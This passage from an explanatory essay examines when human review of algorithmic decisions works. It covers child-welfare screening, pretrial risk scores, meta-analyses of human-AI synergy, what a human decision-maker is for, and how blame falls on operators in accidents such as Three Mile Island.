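Their choices seem to have been good. Among the cases they looked into in that same band of displayed scores, investigators offered services in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. This is a useful second test because the corrected score is only a prediction.

The workers had information the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it mattered that the workers had time to look and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool showed them a score without reasons. If it had displayed the inputs, someone might have spotted the zeros, but workers might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

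These conditions could not be varied in the study, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still sent investigators to 57% of the families whom the screen had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. People are also well placed to catch this kind of fault, because the correct facts were in the records. The same workers might not recognise a wrong prediction that the tool had made from correct data.

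### Judges who often disagree

American judges have the authority to disagree with pretrial scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and they have a strong professional identity as decision-makers. Many do depart from the scores, and researchers including Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac have studied the results. Supporters had expected the scores to bring a sharp and lasting fall in incarceration. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who review this research, report that some studies found no effect and others found a much smaller fall. They describe a consensus that this is in large part because judges differ in how closely they follow the recommendations.

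Unequal compliance also widened some disparities between Black and white defendants and between poor and rich ones. Alex Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration in Kentucky grew after courts began using a risk score, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the score's recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

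The first of these can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants and the tool recommends releasing all of them. Judges in County A release 90% of each racial group, and judges in County B release 60%.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| County B | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
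| Both | 84 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

No judge in either county could see this gap in her own courtroom; someone would have to compare the counties to find it. Letting the tool decide alone would remove this gap, but any bias in the scores would carry through to the decisions.

A judge may have a good reason to override a score. For example, she may release a young defendant with a high score because she thinks youth reduces blame, which the score doesn't measure. But judges who have good reasons in individual cases can still produce a pattern that none of them would defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low. A high override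 rate alone would not reveal that judges corrected errors in one direction better than in the other.

### Conditions that separate the cases

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in a perspective article, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The cases fit this fairly well. According to ProPublica's sources, Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor the file. The naviHealth staff, if the newsletter is right, had authority but could use it only at their own risk. The Allegheny workers had time and the records. They needed a supervisor's permission to reject the highest scores, but still turned down about a third of the cases marked as mandatory.

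But those three conditions don't explain the judges, who have much more authority than call workers. The difference is probably partly in the task. An Allegheny worker could find a missing record by looking for it, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will come back for trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people generally predict such behaviour less accurately than statistical models do. Judges also had no common standard for when to depart from a score, and researchers could see the effects of their inconsistency only by comparing many decisions.

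A human check therefore seems most likely to work when the reviewer has access to evidence the machine missed, knows how to use it, and can act on it without too great a burden, and when someone else monitors the pattern of overrides. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, and nobody assigned the conditions at random. A check may also meet these conditions at first and later stop meeting them. The Allegheny workers had learned to read the records before they saw a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether recruits who start with the tool will do as well.

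## What pooled experiments show about people and AI working together

Experiments can assign conditions at random, which nobody did in the agencies and companies above. But each usually tests a single task on a limited group of people, and their results conflict. In some experiments, a person working with an AI does better than either would alone, and in others the person makes the AI's answers worse. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and find out when it is larger or smaller.

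For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Out of 5,126 papers, they kept 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons, or effects.

### Putting the experiments on one scale

Vaccaro and colleagues needed a common scale to combine the experiments, since one may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in predicted house prices. They converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office decide 80% of test claims correctly without the algorithm and 84% with it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage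 points. The four-point gain is 0.4 standard deviations, so *g* is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The same four points would give a *g* of 0.8 if the standard deviation were only five points. Part of the spread between people's scores is luck. A caseworker who is right 80% of the time will have scores that vary by about ten points from one 15-claim test to the next, but by less than two points on a test of 500 claims. The same improvement can therefore give a larger *g* on a longer test. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their experiments ranged from 15 test images to 500, and that their method doesn't account for this variation.

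They calculated separate averages for augmentation, the gain over the person alone, and synergy, the gain over the better of the person or the AI alone. In an earlier draft, they called augmentation "weak synergy". According to the referee reports in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected that synergy should benefit both sides, and that a strong AI helping a weaker person does only what Google or PowerPoint does. The authors then changed the name.

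### Better than the person, worse than the best

On average, people did better with an AI than without one (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI would beat about 74% of people working without one. But the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so if accuracy were all that mattered, it would have been better to use only the person or only the AI.

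The results varied widely around these averages. For synergy, *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that chance in sampling participants can't explain, was 97.7%. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of the 315 effects (44%) were positive, meaning the combination came out ahead. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to how any particular office would fare.

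The results varied partly with whether the person or the AI did better alone, and partly with whether the task was to make a decision (such as choosing from a list or estimating a number) or to create something open-ended (such as a text or an image).

| Experiments | Effects | Synergy (*g*, 95% interval) | Augmentation (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
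| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Tasks with two possible answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 0.56 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |

The gain for creation tasks could be zero, since its interval includes zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do, while in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Decisions with more than two options showed no clear gain or loss. The benefits office, where a caseworker grants or refuses each claim and the algorithm may well be more accurate than she is, resembles the groups with the largest losses, but these groups overlap, so their losses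 can't be added together.

Results in the pooled data differed most by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same participant pool, the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%.

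Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, a team that picked the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The teams came within five points of that limit on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews, where people working alone did little better than guessing. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody trained one group to be better at the task and then compared it with another.

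People also scored lower than a stronger AI when they could question it. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions, mostly about law and medicine. The researchers suggested ways to cross-examine a language model that scored 75% on its own, but participants were right 71% of the time after talking to it, up from 55% unaided.

Vaccaro and colleagues report a third comparison in their supplement, between the human-AI combination and the AI alone, which an agency needs when deciding whether to add a reviewer to its algorithm. The combination had an average *g* of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, but the effect depended on which was better alone. Adding a person to a better AI lowered performance (−0.53), while adding a person who was better than the AI raised it a great deal (2.20). An agency therefore needs to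 know whether its algorithm or its reviewers perform better alone before it can use the average.

The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high. Small experiments with unimpressive results seem to be missing from the literature on augmentation, which suggests that researchers or journals are more willing to publish results in which people improve with an AI. The same tests found no sign of this bias for synergy. The synergy estimate also stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single experiment or paper was left out.

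### The same question for generative AI

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in studies from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. This trend gave some reason to expect better results from chatbots and other generative tools.

An October preprint by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, suggests that they have not. It covers only experiments with generative AI and barely overlaps with the earlier set. It pools 1,955 effects from 420 papers and finds an average augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), close to the earlier figure. Average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

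The synergy figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how the AI did alone. Comparing only people with and without a chatbot can show whether the chatbot helps, but not whether it would have done better unaided. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest. In the 2024 analysis every effect counted towards both averages, but in the preprint the two averages come from largely different experiments, so the gap between them is harder to interpret.

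AI agents did nearly all the work of the review. The pipeline followed citations from an initial set of papers and collected 15,495 records. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, screened titles and abstracts and passed 2,403 papers. Another, GPT-6 Astra, read those papers, decided which met the criteria and extracted the numbers. The authors themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each of the three stages, and call these checks "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study".

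They also had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted numbers. This is reassuring, but as many as one paper in ten could still contain such errors. Missing papers are harder to find. If one in every 100 rejected records was really an eligible paper, the review would lack about 130 papers, compared with the 420 it included, and a check of 30 records would probably not find any of them. The omissions would distort the averages only if the missing papers had different results. They also acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

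Still, two reviews with different methods and mostly different experiments found similar averages, which makes it less likely that either result is a fluke. The reviews share three authors and the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't rule out a problem with those definitions.

### Explanations and divided work

The two analyses differ on the effect of explanations, which many designers add in the hope that reviewers will recognise bad advice. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no detectable difference to average synergy (−0.25 with explanations, −0.21 without) or average augmentation (0.62 with, 0.65 without). Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should put less emphasis on explanations. In the 2026 data, people gained more when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one). The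 preprint reports no matching result for synergy.

Explanations may have become more useful, because generative models explain themselves in ordinary sentences, while older systems often highlighted words or listed the factors behind a score. Or the larger collection of augmentation effects may only have made a small difference visible. Neither possibility means that explanations help people reject wrong advice. Average scores could also rise because fluent explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right.

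The findings on divided work also differ, though they point in the same direction. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their four effects had an average synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether synergy was positive or negative. In the 2026 data, some division of labour was associated with higher augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and higher synergy (*p* = 0.031).

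Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory. They tested many features separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, which raises the odds that some differences will look significant by chance. The synergy result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold after the standard correction for only two tests. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that divide easily, or put more care into the design. Separating these influences would require randomly assigning the same task to divided and undivided arrangements.

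### Whether participants could learn

People can only learn when to trust an AI if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked which of the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after a case. Only ten did, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effects. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice and judged 30 cases without learning the right answers.

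The re-analysis found an average synergy of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both figures are compatible with zero. Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. They estimate an 84% probability that feedback goes with higher synergy.

Feedback made a bigger difference in experiments where the AI explained its answers. In those, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. This might be part of why the 2024 analysis found no effect of explanations, since it averaged over experiments with and without feedback.

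The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 effects combined explanations with feedback, and the interval around their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the comparison is between different experiments, with different tasks and people. Berger and colleagues added to their model, one at a time, the features that the 2024 analysis had examined. The direction of the results stayed the same, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Only three of the ten studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. In three data sets that contained the individual answers, participants learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals.

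If Berger and colleagues are right, the pooled averages underestimate what people could achieve with an AI after practice. The averages may still be a fair guide to an office like the invented benefits agency, where caseworkers rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong. Any feedback they did get would be less complete than in these experiments. A caseworker who heard only about successful appeals would see a skewed sample of outcomes, much as the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study did.

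### What kind of arrangement the experiments tested

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Berger and colleagues recorded that the AI offered one answer in 283 of the 370 effects and several in 85. In 236, participants could see the AI's output while they decided, and in 114 they decided first and could then revise. In only two, the AI acted unless the person stopped it. So these experiments almost entirely test checkpoints, and they hardly test the arrangement in which a person is on the loop and may veto a decision.

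This limits what we can conclude from the negative average. The average is good evidence against the assumption that a person who reviews an AI's answers will usually improve on a strong AI. It gives no reason to think that people and machines can't do better together under another arrangement, because researchers had hardly tried any others. It also doesn't show that another arrangement would work. The 2024 data contain only four effects from divided tasks, and the 2026 association needs an experiment to confirm it. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for better ways of combining people and AI.

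Designing the whole system raises questions that the pooled experiments couldn't answer. All 370 effects came from laboratory or online experiments in which participants did a single task. None of the experiments compared a caseload of 200 with one of 1,000, or a manager who welcomes overrides with one who punishes them, and none had an auditor who read the week's decisions to correct the AI.

These differences could push the results either way. An office with 2.4 minutes for each claim might get less from its reviewers than an experiment gets from its participants. But a reviewer with her own source of evidence has more to contribute than most of these participants had. A participant who classifies a picture generally has only the same picture as the AI, while the staff of Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline could open records that their tool had misread.

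### A baseline that benefits from luck

The baseline for synergy is the higher of two imperfectly measured scores. Suppose caseworkers and an algorithm are each truly right 80% of the time, and a test of either has a standard error of five points. The higher of the two scores will average almost 83%, because it tends to be the one raised by chance. A combination that was also truly right 80% of the time would then appear nearly three points worse. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of ten points, this would be a *g* of about −0.28, a larger loss than the average in the 2024 analysis.

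That example is close to a worst case. If the algorithm were really right 90% of the time, the same measurement errors would raise the baseline by only about a quarter of a point, because the caseworkers would seldom score higher than it by luck. An average over many participants usually has an error smaller than five points, and if everyone judges the same cases, an easy set raises the combination's score too. The bias therefore matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good. It may account for some of the average loss, but it can't explain why people who were better than the AI gained so much from its help, because the bias would have made that gain look smaller.

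### Which tasks, and which errors

The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI alone did better than the person alone in 249 of the 370 effects. The average effect was −0.54 in that group and 0.46 where the person did better. Weighting these by group size gives about −0.21, close to the overall result. If the person had done better in 54% of the effects instead of 33%, with the same group averages, the overall average would have been about zero. One of the journal's referees suspected that researchers prefer tasks at which AI does well, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the choice of topics may have biased their sample. They also excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do without the other, since they needed a score for each alone.

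The referee mainly objected that average accuracy is the wrong measure for high-stakes work. The referee wrote that algorithms may already beat people on average at predicting bail outcomes or reading scans, but people stay involved because of errors in unusual cases. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that a person might be worth including for this reason even if the AI were more accurate and cheaper, and proposed measures that weight each kind of error by how serious its consequences are.

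At the benefits office, review raises the number of errors from 50 a week to 68. Suppose that two of the original 50 are disastrous, such as cutting off a family with no other income, and that caseworkers catch both and cause no new disastrous ones. The review would then be worth having if each disastrous error was more than ten times as bad as an ordinary one.

The pooled experiments can't show whether reviewers catch such errors. Many report only overall accuracy, and a test of 30 cases, the typical length in the 2024 set, has about a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The referee's argument for human review and the argument that reviewers would also miss the rare errors are therefore both untested in these data. The experiments on vigilance give some reason to worry that reviewers would miss them, since people are worst at watching for rare faults.

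Other outcomes are also hard to judge from the averages. The 2026 preprint combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, but a faster decision may be of little use to a claimant if it is wrong. The preprint also notes that its estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Caseworkers could therefore perform better with an algorithm this year, as both analyses suggest they would, while gradually losing the ability to decide claims without one.

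## What a human decision-maker is for besides accuracy

The invented benefits agency's algorithm gets 50 claims a week wrong on its own, and caseworkers' review raises that to 68. If accuracy were all that mattered, the agency should let the algorithm decide and give the caseworkers other work. Many people would object to that, and some of their reasons have little to do with the number of errors.

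### What the person is supposed to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that lawmakers who want a person in an automated process rarely say what that person is for. It lists nine possible roles, and one person may fill several.

A human decision-maker's most obvious role is to correct the machine's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but even if review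 explains the whole difference, the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

A human decision-maker can also correct an output that would be right for most people but is wrong for the person being assessed. Software that estimates surgical risk may assume that the patient can be given blood. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate.

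Human decision-makers also fill roles that have less to do with accuracy. A pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive keeps the system running. A judge can explain a long prison sentence, which helps the prisoner decide whether to contest it. Some people would want a judge to pass that sentence, out of respect for the prisoner's dignity, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. A physician can be accountable for a treatment that software recommended, as long as she had the power, information, judgment and time to decide on it. Regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

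The last three roles are to show that somebody has done something about automation, to protect the decision-maker's own job, and to help people use the software, as a tax adviser does when she enters a client's figures. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are mainly there for show.

The table applies the six main roles to the benefits office, where a hurried reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each claim.

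| Role | What a hurried reviewer can do | What else the agency could do | What claimants might lose without a person on each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Catch those she can see at a glance | Improve the algorithm, audit samples, review flagged claims | Corrections that depend on facts the algorithm never received |
| Keep the office running when the software fails | Little, if she no longer decides claims unaided | Have some staff decide claims by hand every week | Almost nothing, if the agency keeps those staff |
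| Give reasons | Repeat whatever the screen shows | Print the rule and the facts behind each refusal | Answers to their further questions |
| Respect dignity | Very little, since claimants never meet her | Offer a conversation before refusing | The chance to have a person consider their situation |
| Bear accountability | Sign her name | Make a senior official answer for the results | Someone who can explain and reopen this decision |
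| Slow things down | Delay each claim by a few minutes | Impose a waiting period or cap weekly refusals | The expense that discourages careless refusals |

The last row matters more than it may seem to, because the expense of human review can itself protect people. Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that relying only on machines makes each further use of a state power cheaper. The same holds for companies. Cigna's plan to refuse nerve tests, for example, would have saved money only without ordinary reviews, so requiring genuine reviews would have protected those patients even if the reviewers never disagreed with the software. A waiting period would not have done this, because it delays refusals without making them more expensive.

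People may also accept a decision more readily if a person made it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman, in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data was gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party. The benefits agency might therefore win more acceptance by asking claimants for their own payslips than by having a caseworker sign a decision based on a data broker's file.

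### Individual justice

Suppose the agency must refuse a late claim unless the claimant had good cause. One woman missed the deadline because she was sleeping in a chair beside her son's hospital bed, and she sent a letter explaining this. The algorithm learned from past decisions, in which late claims nearly always failed, and it doesn't process letters. Its recommendation to refuse may be an excellent guess about late claimants in general, but it doesn't account for why she was late, which matters most in her case.

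Individual justice is the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. An algorithm that learns from past cases generalises by design. The agency could add hospital stays to its data, but the next claimant may have a reason that nobody thought to record. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes a similar contrast about the courts. Predictive algorithms rely on knowledge of whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally drawn its credibility from carefully evaluating the individual.

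A caseworker can read the woman's letter, but a hurried one probably won't. Caseworkers also generalise, and one who has heard many excuses may dismiss hers after the first line. So even if Binns is right that individual justice needs a person, having a person check the output doesn't guarantee it.

Huq doubts that individual circumstances matter as often as this example suggests, because the law often settles in advance which facts count. A driver has much less to argue about under a speed limit of 50 miles an hour than under an order to drive reasonably. If the agency must refuse everyone who earns above a fixed amount, a claimant who earns more gains nothing by explaining her situation to a caseworker. "Good cause" is more open, but Huq expects officials who apply such a standard to thousands of cases to end up with informal rules about which facts count. He would also rather add a missing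 fact to the algorithm's data than have reviewers correct for it one claimant at a time, since their corrections might delay fixing the data.

That answer works well for hospital stays, which will come up again, but less well for rare or new reasons. Huq himself holds that machines are unsuitable when there is too little past data or a decision has an ethical component. Whether a reason excuses a late claim seems to be partly an ethical question. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many of the 1,000 weekly claims involve such questions. If ten do, the case for individual justice supports human judgment on those ten but gives little reason for it on the rest.

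Individual justice also conflicts with consistency. Binns (2020) points out that it contradicts what computer scientists call individual fairness, roughly the principle of treating similar people similarly. Two caseworkers who each consider a late claim on its merits may reach opposite answers. Huq's example is federal sentencing in the United States. After the Supreme Court began freeing judges from binding guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. More varied sentences aren't necessarily worse, since uniform guidelines can be uniformly harsh. But whether a claimant gets a sympathetic caseworker is partly luck.

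### Predictions and accusations

The demand to treat people as individuals is stronger for some decisions than for others. Huq explains why with the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room who bets that it is blue will usually be right, and so will a friend who walks past and sees blue, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If the screen turns out to be green, the person who guessed was unlucky, while the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

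Suppose nine in ten claimants with a certain pattern of bank deposits have hidden some income. The agency might reasonably use the pattern to choose whose accounts to examine. If it fined everyone with the pattern, it would also fine the tenth who had hidden nothing. The fines would discourage cheating less, too, because claimants could not avoid them by being truthful. Huq accepts this point about deterrence but does not think it justifies a right to a human decision, because deterrence is mainly the state's concern, a machine can use evidence about the individual, and a person can rely on statistics.

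A similar limit applies to criminal punishment. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that tools such as COMPAS infringe the right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate would not solve this. If that is right, adding a judge won't solve it either when she lengthens a sentence because of the score, since she would still be punishing the defendant partly for what other people with similar records went on to do.

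### Whether being judged by a machine is demeaning

Another objection to automated decisions is that they treat people as objects, reducing a claimant to her data and giving her no chance to say who she is. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weaker one, a person shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening or reconsidering. A caseworker who approves a refusal without reading it might satisfy the strong version but not the weaker one.

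A third version, which legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson develop in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, concerns equality between the person who judges and the person who is judged. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend each other's work, democratic values require that anyone who dispenses justice also be subject to the laws she applies. A caseworker could lose her job and need benefits herself, which an algorithm never could. Better accuracy doesn't answer this objection, so it is perhaps the strongest reason to have a person decide every claim. But the caseworker has to judge the claim herself, and her signature alone doesn't show that she did.

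Huq replies that human judgment can be demeaning too. In crowded welfare offices and criminal courts, people have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who may size them up in a few moments and may dislike or be prejudiced against them. Huq suggests that many people would keep more of their dignity if a machine handled the matter impersonally. He cites Woebot, an automated therapist whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and thinks an automated system might likewise spare welfare recipients some stigma.

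Huq offers these comparisons as suggestions, and the one with Woebot is loose because people chose to talk to Woebot and it couldn't stop their rent money. A claimant might well prefer to report her income to a machine and still want a person to hear her if it refused her claim. Huq also wonders whether the wish to deal with a person is a passing habit, and whether our children will find automated decisions ordinary. They may, but an agency still has to decide how to treat people who mind now.

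His larger argument is about errors. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one employee looked into it. Huq thinks her story is a misleading argument for giving everyone a right to a human decision, because it doesn't show the errors that reviewers would add in other people's cases. He also argues that not everyone with a good case would ask for review. People with money and education would be more likely to ask, some of them with weak cases, and a reviewer couldn't easily tell who was telling the truth.

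Huq proposes considering a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed data and would have to perform as well as its industry normally expects. He leaves open what equality, privacy and due process would add. For someone like Taylor, this right would mean better data and regular audits, which could also help people who never complain.

Huq says the errors that would remain are like wrongful convictions, some of which the reasonable doubt standard tolerates. But a criminal court also lets each defendant answer the evidence before it convicts. A defender of human decisions could accept all of Huq's claims about averages and still hold that the agency owes Taylor an answer about her own case. Huq is also arguing against a legal right that every individual could invoke. He accepts that people should design and audit these systems and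 that human decisions may be useful in particular places, so an agency could agree with him about the right and still keep its caseworkers.

### A hearing or a signature

A signature and a hearing both put a person into the process, but they do very different things for the woman who filed late.

In the first case, a caseworker spends 2.4 minutes on her claim, doesn't reach the letter, and approves the refusal. The woman receives a notice with the caseworker's name on it. When she phones, the clerk who answers can't help, like the Department of Motor Vehicles clerk described by Crootof and colleagues who can only reply "that's all the computer will let me do." Two people have dealt with her claim, but nobody who could change the decision has considered her reason for being late.

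In the second case, the agency pays the algorithm's recommended grants without review and holds its 300 recommended refusals until a caseworker has spoken to each claimant. The caseworker has the file, can grant the claim, and must tell the claimant which rule and which facts count against them. Five caseworkers could then spend 40 minutes on each refusal instead of 12 minutes on every claim. Because the caseworker phones the claimant, the arrangement doesn't favour people who know how to appeal. Claimants who would find the call humiliating could write instead.

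If the caseworkers corrected wrong recommendations and overturned right ones at the same rates as before, the office would make 51 errors a week, one more than the algorithm alone. The hearings could reduce errors, because claimants would supply facts that the algorithm lacked, or increase them, because some claimants would lie convincingly. The agency would have to measure the effect. It would also need legal authority to make the 700 grants without human review.

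### Several jobs for one person

Even 40 minutes may not be enough for everything people expect of a caseworker. If she spends 25 of them listening and explaining, she has 15 left to read the file, so she may catch fewer errors. If the agency gives her more time, claimants wait longer, and someone who can't pay the rent may prefer a quick decision to a courteous one. The extra time protects people from wrongful refusals, but the longer wait harms others with valid claims.

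Other roles conflict too. Caseworkers who handle only the algorithm's refusals get no practice with ordinary claims, so they may struggle to take over when the software fails. If managers hold a caseworker accountable for every override but never for following the algorithm, she has a reason not to correct it. The more freely she responds to individual circumstances, the more her decisions will differ from her colleagues'.

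The stated role may also hide another one, since professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily claim that they are needed to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues accept that protecting jobs can be a legitimate aim, but they want people to argue for it openly, because a better algorithm might be the right way to reduce errors and wouldn't protect jobs. They recommend that lawmakers state which role they intend, or at least require designers to do so, since different roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs to see how the machine reached them but may not need to change them.

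Stating the caseworkers' role also lets the agency measure whether they fulfil it. If they are there to correct errors, it can compare the errors they correct with those they introduce. If they are there to hear claimants, it can count how many of the people it refused had first spoken to someone with the authority to approve their claim.

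## Who is blamed when a supervised system fails

Caseworkers at the invented benefits agency miss 30 of the algorithm's 50 weekly errors. If one of the missed errors leaves a family without money for rent, the family will find a caseworker's name on the refusal. The caseworker didn't choose the algorithm, set the caseload or design the screen, and the people who did aren't named. The arrangement may still seem to be working as intended, because one of the roles people give a human decision-maker is to be accountable.

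### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the driver. Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology's standing, whereas a car's crumple zone protects a person.

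Elish's idea goes further than scapegoating, because the rules and the design can direct blame at the operator before anything goes wrong. In the United States, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft. Courts have consistently upheld it, although software controls a typical flight for far longer than the pilot does. Regulators also certify the autopilot separately from the pilot, and it counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

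The benefits agency could achieve the same result by defining the algorithm's output as a recommendation. A wrong output then becomes a wrong decision only when a caseworker approves it, so on paper only caseworkers make wrong decisions.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Elish tells it, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off some of the water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The backup supply couldn't replace it because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

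No indicator showed the operators in the control room that the backup valves were closed, and no gauge directly measured the level of cooling water. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Misled by that tank's level and faced with many alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and overrode the safety system by switching off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically.

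The designers had planned for an automated plant with limited human oversight and had not given the operators an adequate picture of its physical state. Managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe, and had workers test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found "systemic" problems and recommended more attention to how people and machines work together. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish observes that "human error" usually refers to operators, though people also designed the control room.

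### Air France 447

The operators at Three Mile Island lacked essential information, but the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more of it, so their case is harder to judge. Their Airbus was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. Airbus's designers had chosen to have the computers respond to such a failure by handing primary control to the pilots and withdrawing some of the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

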